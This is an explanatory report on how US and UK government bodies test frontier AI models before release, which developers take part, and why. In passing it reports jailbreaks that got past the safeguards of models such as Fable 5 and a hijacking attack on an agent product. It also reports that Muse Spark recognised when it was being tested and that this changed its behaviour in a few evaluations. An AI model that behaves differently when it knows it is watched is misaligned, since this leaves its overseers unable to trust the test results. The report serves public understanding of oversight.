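# Uneven developer participation in government testing of frontier AI

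## How governments test AI models before release

In pre-release testing, government specialists evaluate a new AI model before the public can use it. The United States and the United Kingdom do most of this testing. Both rely on agreements with developers, since neither country has a law that requires developers to submit models before release. The specialists look for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Not all developers submit their models, and testers mostly get Chinese models, and other models that anyone can download, after their public release.

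Testing concentrates on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A frontier model of 2024 would not count as one now. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and users can reach the model only through those servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and alter it.

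A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. If testers find a dangerous ability after launch, the developer of a closed model can filter the relevant requests, close accounts or take the model down. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its own page, but other people will already have copies, and they can choose whether to install a correction. Safeguards against harmful use also hold up less well in open-weight models. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them, and a user with moderate skill and computing power can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A finding before release can still keep a dangerous open-weight model off the internet, while a later one can only help people prepare.

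### The British and American testing bodies

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, political leaders agreed to link them with institutes in Japan, France, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (usually abbreviated UK AISI) in 2025. It is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and cannot demand a model from a developer or stop a launch.

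Its American counterpart sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency, and has had three names. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the renamed centre would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential, in keeping with the administration's light approach to regulation, while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

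The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026, almost certainly because of an order President Donald Trump gave at the end of September. The order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" on their websites and in their reports and letters, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters was using the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most of the centre's evaluations came out under the name CAISI, which is still more convenient to use.

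NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's remit, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI also assesses the AI systems of adversary countries and looks for backdoors in them. Its staff must also guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, a duty that fits oddly with the others. The remit does not include a regulator's powers to issue licences, impose fines, demand documents or halt a release.

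CAISI is also small, and its leadership is unsettled. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader.

The US government as a whole has stronger powers than its testers do. In June 2026 it put two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. The controls effectively took the models off the market until the company and the government had worked on the models' security, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Export controls are legally separate from testing agreements, which give CAISI no authority to use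 them.

### The course of a test

A test starts from a standing agreement between developer and tester. CAISI announced several new agreements in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements allow for joint research and for evaluating models before and after public release. A developer with such an agreement counts as a participant but still chooses which models to submit.

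When a new model is nearly ready, a participating developer gives the testers access to it. The testers may connect privately to the developer's servers or run a copy on machines that the government controls. Testing an earlier version may miss abilities that later training adds, but testing an almost finished one leaves little time to fix problems before launch.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn very little from a refusal. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may be incapable of helping, or it may be capable but trained to refuse, in which case a patient user might find a way round the training. With the safeguards off, testers can measure the ability itself. They can then test the ordinary version to see how hard it is to get at that ability. Testers who receive only the ordinary version have to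 guess what the model can do from how hard it is to get it to help.

Testing consists largely of set tasks. A tester interested in hacking might give the model a program with a known flaw and count how often the model finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. According to NIST, the taskforce included more than ten agencies by May 2026, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work can require secret government knowledge. The British and American bodies sometimes work together. NIST's news list includes a joint pre-release test from when both still had "Safety" in their names, and another joint exercise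 in 2026.

The testers then report back to the developer. Under the first US agreements, from August 2024, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British partner. NIST's 2026 announcement referred to "driving voluntary product improvements". The developer can fix the model, delay its release, or release it unchanged on schedule, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI can overrule that decision.

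A signed agreement does not prove that the developer submitted a particular model, and even a completed test may not have changed anything. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That total appears to include tests done both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many had led a developer to change or delay a product.

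### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second channel for testing AI models in the United States, which covers only hacking. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to do two things.

They had to set up a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to define a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model could lead the world in biology and still not be covered.

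They also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property;
- work with the government to select "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

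Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen before the public launch. News reports usually describe it as a period before public release, as did Forlini. The partners might include operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, since Trump told the Secretary of Homeland Security elsewhere in the order to ease their access to covered models where appropriate. Early access lets defenders find and patch their own weak points before attackers have the same tool.

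Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still meet the terms. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order is clearer about who decides than about who runs the tests. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) share responsibility for both the benchmarks and the framework. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST. The order does not name CAISI, although Reuters wrote in October that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework. The wording makes clear that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

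### The August framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration has not released the text, so what the public knows about it comes from people who took part in meetings with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account.

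According to Axios, the White House had added a requirement, absent from the order, that a covered frontier model be closed. The model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the people Axios spoke to had seen no clear definition of either. The NSA's threshold might provide a definition, but the government classifies that too and shares it with developers only as it sees fit. Companies with less advanced systems expected the arrangement not to cover them.

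The White House left open models out of the August framework and specified that nothing in it should restrict them once they are public. This is consistent with the administration's wish to avoid regulating publication. It also excludes the models for which findings after release are least useful, because nobody can recall their weights. An American developer preparing a very capable open-weight model could still ask CAISI to test it, but outside the framework.

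For closed models, the framework mostly covers how the models are handled during a review of up to 30 days. They would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to act on them. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments, so it is uncertain whether UK AISI could get access to a model this way.

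Accounts differ on whether the companies accepted the proposed arrangement. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting. Both accounts can be right, because the companies could have agreed in the meeting without signing anything. Neither shows that any company submitted a model under the new terms. The administration has since continued to rely on voluntary measures. At the end of September, it obtained a joint commitment from six companies to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described this as part of a continuing policy of self-regulation.

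### Three routes to a model

A government needs the developer's agreement to get early access to a model. Without one, it can still examine the model through the public interface, as a customer would, or download the weights if the developer has published them.

| Route | Earliest moment | What the tester can examine | What the tester misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access by agreement | Before release | The coming model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Any model the developer withholds, and changes made after the test |
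| Public interface | Day of release | The finished product with its safeguards on | Abilities that lie behind refusals and filters |
| Downloaded weights | Day the weights appear | The model itself, on the tester's own machines, with refusals trained away if necessary | Filters and monitoring on the developer's own service, and how the developer trained the model |

The public interface gives the poorest view of what a model can do. The developer can read the tester's requests, slow them down, close the account, or replace the model between tests. Sensitive subjects are especially hard to test this way, because a government checking whether a foreign company's model understands a classified matter would have to send the question to that company's servers. The interface does give a fair picture of what ordinary users encounter, including safeguards, unlike an early-access test on a version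 with the safeguards removed.

Downloaded weights come closest to the access a participating developer provides, and in some ways they are better. The tester can run the model in a closed facility, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version months later, and retrain the model to see what a determined user could get out of it. The developer doesn't have to know about the test. CAISI has relied on this access for Chinese models. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI examined in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. The disadvantage is that CAISI gets the weights at the same time as everyone else, so people can use the model before a thorough evaluation is finished.

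### Controllers and feedback

Safety engineers have terms for arrangements like these, many of them from Nancy Leveson's work at MIT on accidents in complex systems. A controller acts on a process to keep it safe. Here the controller is the government tester, and the process is the developer's work of building and releasing AI models. The controller depends on feedback, or information about how the process is going, which the tester gets mainly from test results. The tester uses this feedback to form a process model, which is a picture of the current state of the process (not an AI model). Suppose a developer submits a system in March, and the tester finds that it can break into poorly defended networks. The tester can then warn the people who run such networks and advise the developer to tighten the safeguards. In September the developer finishes a much stronger system but does not submit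 it. The tester gets no feedback on the new system, so its process model still describes the March system, and its September warnings are based on what it found six months earlier.

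## Which developers submit models and which do not

Five American developers have announced agreements that let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Meta was still negotiating in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced an agreement since. Much less is public about which models these companies have submitted.

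### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements under the Biden administration, and it was unclear whether these would survive the change of president, but CAISI kept both. When NIST announced the three new agreements on 5 May 2026, it said that CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the new administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson said that both older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, states what two parties intend to do and usually has no legal force. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

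NIST described its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as building on "previously announced partnerships". MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the participants have submitted

The clearest examples of pre-release testing are from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The institutes published a report on each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, so outsiders can be confident that Anthropic and OpenAI submitted those two models.

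CAISI's later total of more than 40 evaluations is much less informative, because NIST did not name the models. NIST gave the figure on the same day it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so those agreements can have contributed little or nothing to it. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were then about 20 months old. If all the evaluations were of those two companies' models, CAISI would have completed about two a month, which is probably faster than the companies released major models. The total may include several tests of the same model, tests of minor versions, and evaluations of models that were already public, so it does not show how many models each developer submitted before release.

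News reports can make contact between a company and the government sound like a test. In May 2026, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had confirmed discussions with US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Those discussions could have involved anything from a briefing to full access for testers.

Developers can fill some of these gaps in the system cards that many publish with new models. A system card describes a model's abilities and the safety tests it went through, and the developer can use it to name any government testers. But the developer chooses what to include, so a card that mentions no government test does not prove that none took place.

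The unpublished August framework has not made matters clearer, since outsiders do not know whether it requires anyone to disclose which models companies submit.

### Meta's own tests of Muse Spark

Meta had no agreement with CAISI when it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, in April 2026. It had published the weights of many earlier models under the name Llama, but it released Muse Spark as the model behind its own assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, is the fullest public account of the model's risks.

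Meta assessed three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of human control over AI. Its rules allow a release only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as high because it could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out one of the attacks it was worried about. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and set up systems to detect people who kept trying and to monitor suspicious behaviour over longer periods. Meta judged that these measures lowered the risk enough for release.

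Muse Spark's safeguards worked better against simple requests than against persistent attackers. The model refused 98% of the requests in one biology test and more than 99% in a test about chemical agents, beating the three rival models in Meta's comparison. In a broader test of prohibited content, Meta used another AI model as an attacker that could adapt its approach over several turns. The attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Outside specialists also found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

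Meta was less worried about hacking and rated the risk as moderate or lower, partly because Muse Spark was behind its rivals in carrying out multi-step attacks. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a nearly identical set.

Apollo Research, an independent safety lab, also tested Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This can make results unreliable, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch.

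Meta disclosed a good deal, including unflattering results. It also chose most of the tests, set the threshold and decided that its own product had passed. Government testers could have given a second opinion with no stake in the launch, and could have drawn on classified knowledge about weapons. Meta's results therefore cannot replace a government test, although the public can learn more from them about Muse Spark than it can learn about any model from NIST's total of 40 evaluations.

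### The pressure on Meta to sign

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Reuters was citing the New York Times, which relied on four people familiar with the confidential request and described Meta as the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government.

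As Stanciuc noted in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), the details of the emails rest on the New York Times' reporting, and neither side had officially disclosed them. But Meta confirmed the main point when it told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". It had evidently not signed by then, but it had not refused either. Some headlines called Meta a holdout, which suggests a firm objection rather than a slow negotiation.

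No public report that Meta signed appears to have followed. It may have signed without an announcement, since the negotiations were confidential.

Meta did join the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the six-company commitment of 29 September, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was largely responsible for the accord. Gold reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026) that Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for it, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

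The accord is a page long and has no penalties or timetable. The external auditors it calls for could find problems that Meta's own staff missed, but hiring them does not give CAISI access to a model.

Microsoft and Amazon went to the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but did not sign it. Microsoft does have an agreement with CAISI, whereas Meta signed the accord but has no known agreement with CAISI. News that a company has "signed up to AI safety" could refer to either the accord or a CAISI agreement.

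Early access became more pressing in October, when Meta said that a newer model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude. According to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. If it does, it cannot recall them. Meta has no known agreement with CAISI, so there is no good reason to assume that CAISI tested Muse Wonder first.

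### Open-weight models from the United States and Europe

Several other Western companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and the French developer Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia also publishes open-weight models.

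OpenAI is the only one of these four companies with a known CAISI agreement. It was already a participant when it released gpt-oss, so it could have submitted the model but did not have to. In its own testing, OpenAI retrained a copy of gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might do with the downloaded weights. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high capability in those areas.

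Less evidence is available about the other three developers. NIST's announcement in May did not mention agreements with Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral. However, a company can show a government one model without making a standing agreement, and neither side has to announce it, so the public list of agreements does not show whether any government saw Ergo, Large 4 or Nvidia's models before their release. For an early test, Amazon and Mistral would have had to approach CAISI, UK AISI or another government body directly, because the August framework leaves out open models.

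Amazon and Nvidia also had no announced agreements, although the New York Times described Meta as the only major American developer without one. Either the newspaper did not count them as major developers of AI models, or they had unannounced agreements. The first explanation seems more likely. Excluding them was reasonable for a story about the most capable models, but it leaves out companies whose models anyone can download and alter.

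Meta's tests of Muse Spark suggest that such models can matter even when they are not at the frontier. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on difficult steps towards making and using chemical or biological weapons. The best open model scored 56.3 on the biological steps, compared with Muse Spark's 50.0, and 53.3 on the chemical steps, compared with Muse Spark's 66.7. Both scored 92.0 on the practical steps of carrying out a plan. Meta considered Muse Spark's abilities in this area dangerous enough to need several layers of safeguards, but a model with broadly similar scores was already available for download.

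### The dispute over British access

A developer can also work with one government's testers while withholding a model from another's. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

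The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but another part of the government was now trying to decide who else could test the models, and when.

Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from all but a group of US organisations. It said that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access, although Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

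The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test them, relying on Politico's report of the White House request. Neither company confirmed this. Politico published its story two days after the launch, when British testers could already examine the models as ordinary customers. The institute stood to lose testing time before the launch and any special access the developers would have given it.

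A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The official probably meant that American testers should go first whenever a company shares a new model with governments. If the official meant that the US government reviews every frontier model, that would be hard to reconcile with Meta's position in June.

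The June export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models, according to Reuters. That would have shut out British government testers unless officials made an exception.

The administration then reversed its position on UK AISI. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented, and the story did not mention either company submitting another model.

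### Coverage by developer, by model and by use

The table lists the public evidence for each developer. A blank entry for early tests means that the sources do not settle whether the developer submitted models.

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Evidence about early testing of particular models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | The US and UK institutes tested o1 in 2024. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay sharing new models with UK AISI. | Joint US and UK report; MeriTalk; Stan |
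| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | The US and UK institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026. | Joint US and UK report; MeriTalk; Stan |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | NIST named no model. | NIST |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | NIST named no model. | NIST |
| xAI | May 2026 | NIST named no model. | NIST |
| Meta | No known agreement; negotiating in June 2026 | Meta and Apollo Research tested Muse Spark. There is no known government test. | Reuters; Meta |
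| Amazon | No known agreement | Unclear for Ergo | NIST |
| Nvidia | No known agreement | Unclear | NIST |
| Mistral | No known agreement | Unclear for Large 4 | NIST |

Coverage looks highest when counted by developer. Five of the six companies (83%) in the New York Times' account had agreements. The share falls to five of eight (63%) with Amazon and Nvidia included, five of nine (56%) with Mistral added, and five of eleven (45%) with the further addition of DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose models CAISI examined after release. These percentages count developers that have signed agreements, so the share that regularly submits models could be lower.

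A count by model would show more about what testers see, but the public record lacks the information needed to make one. It would require a list of the leading models released in a given period and which of them a government tested before release. NIST's total does not provide this.

The September dispute shows how much a count by developer can differ from a count by model. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let UK AISI test models before release, so a count by developer would have put British coverage of the two companies at 100%. But UK AISI got early access to at most three of the four models in the dispute, and may have got none if both companies did as the White House asked.

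Coverage by use is the share of people's requests to AI that go to models a government tested before release. This share could be higher or lower than the share of models tested. Suppose six developers each release four models in a year, and five of them have agreements and submit two models each. Coverage is then 83% by developer but 42% by model, since testers see 10 of the 24. If those ten are the flagship products and handle 90% of requests, coverage by use is 90%. If the sixth developer puts an untested model into apps that billions of people already have, and it attracts half of all requests, coverage by use cannot exceed 50%.

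The real figure for use is unknown because companies rarely publish how many requests each model handles, and nobody can reliably count what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. Developers also update models after launch, so people may be using a different version from the one the government tested. Meta could affect this count more than any other company without a known agreement, because it can offer a new model to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all at once. An open-weight model with few users would add little to the count, even if one of those users were planning an attack.

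## Why developers take part or stay out

Government testing is voluntary, so each developer decides whether taking part is worth the effort. Most public information about their reasons concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked with the testers longest and publish the most about that work.

### What a developer gains

Government specialists can draw on classified knowledge that a company lacks. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after American warheads, to deal with questions about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts conversations. In early tests, it distinguished worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. Anthropic began running it on conversations with its models.

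Testers also find flaws that the developer's own staff missed. In September 2025, OpenAI described a case involving ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product, but found two new vulnerabilities after launch, when it attacked the released version. Its specialists combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an intruder control the session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

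A developer that wants help finding vulnerabilities may now get more of it from UK AISI than from CAISI. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that the developers chose not to publish. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

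A good test result helps a company's reputation. When Anthropic defended its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it pointed out that the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch. Later that month, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That endorsement is valuable to a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But NIST lists no CAISI report on Fable 5, so customers must rely on Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings.

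The prospect of government business is a weaker incentive to take part than it appears. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI models that agencies might purchase, so experience with CAISI's tests could help a company sell to them. But being a testing partner for about 18 months did not protect Anthropic's government sales when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its models in February 2026. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

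Participants have had more success shaping the rules. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It wants the government to turn such standards into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. In early June, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

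A company that already follows a practice loses little when that practice becomes compulsory, while its rivals may have to hire staff and change their plans. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules for this reason. The accusation is hard to prove or disprove because a company can benefit from a rule and also sincerely believe in it.

### What a developer risks

Delay is the most obvious drawback of participating. A few weeks can matter a great deal when several companies are about to release similar models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had participated for almost two years by then. Transformer described the administration as delaying the model and then approving it, although no law required approval.

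Developers also risk leaks. An unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or hack. No model is publicly known to have leaked from CAISI or UK AISI, but confidential dealings with the government have leaked. The New York Times learned of the administration's emails to Meta, and Bloomberg News obtained the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic.

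An adverse finding can lead a developer to make its model less useful, even when the danger is small. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Amazon was a private tester, but Anthropic would have faced the same choice if CAISI had found the jailbreak.

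### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

Amazon's finding also led to the most serious official intervention so far. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without government approval. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations looking for weaknesses in their own software.

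The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off American users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

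*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what led to the order. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. At 1 p.m. that Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The letter followed shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

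Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when it gave them the same tasks. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Officials thought that the company was too dismissive. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government knew of something worse.

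Pre-release testing does not seem to have led to the order against Anthropic. The company had let American and British testers examine the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release. Amazon found the flaw in the released product, and could have done so even if Anthropic had never worked with government testers. CAISI apparently also tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision.

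Another part of Anthropic's cooperation may have hurt it more. Several weeks before the order, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. The government approved the list, and Anthropic later told it of about 50 additions. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The administration threatened export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the telecommunications company without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the growing list damaged officials' trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

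Keeping the list private would not necessarily have protected Anthropic. American intelligence agencies could have learned about a foreign customer in other ways, and would hardly have trusted the company more for hiding one. Export controls can also apply to a developer with no testing agreement. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic's months of public warnings about how dangerous Mythos could be probably contributed too, as did its poor relations with the administration, although officials denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

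The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". After the intervention harmed it, Anthropic chose to cooperate more. It promised to give government testers more early access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide computing power for government research.

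Other developers could draw the same conclusion. One person familiar with the order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now be careful not to cross the White House. If so, some developers may take part in testing to stay on good terms with officials, even if they expect little from the tests. A court challenge could weaken that pressure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers that Congress did not design for AI systems used over the internet.

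### When silence counts as bad news

Customers could also put pressure on developers to take part. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out how this might happen. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, perhaps because the law punishes false claims, and buyers know the seller has the information. Under these conditions buyers take silence as bad news, and every seller except the worst ends up disclosing, which economists call unravelling.

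Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they value each developer that hasn't published its score at the average for all those that haven't. If nobody publishes, customers value everyone at 50, which undervalues the developers with 90 and 70. When those two publish, the average among the rest falls to 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish too.

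| Scores of the silent developers | Customers' estimate for each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The developers with 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The developer with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The developer with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The developer with 10 can stay silent, but it gains nothing, because customers can work out its score from the other four.

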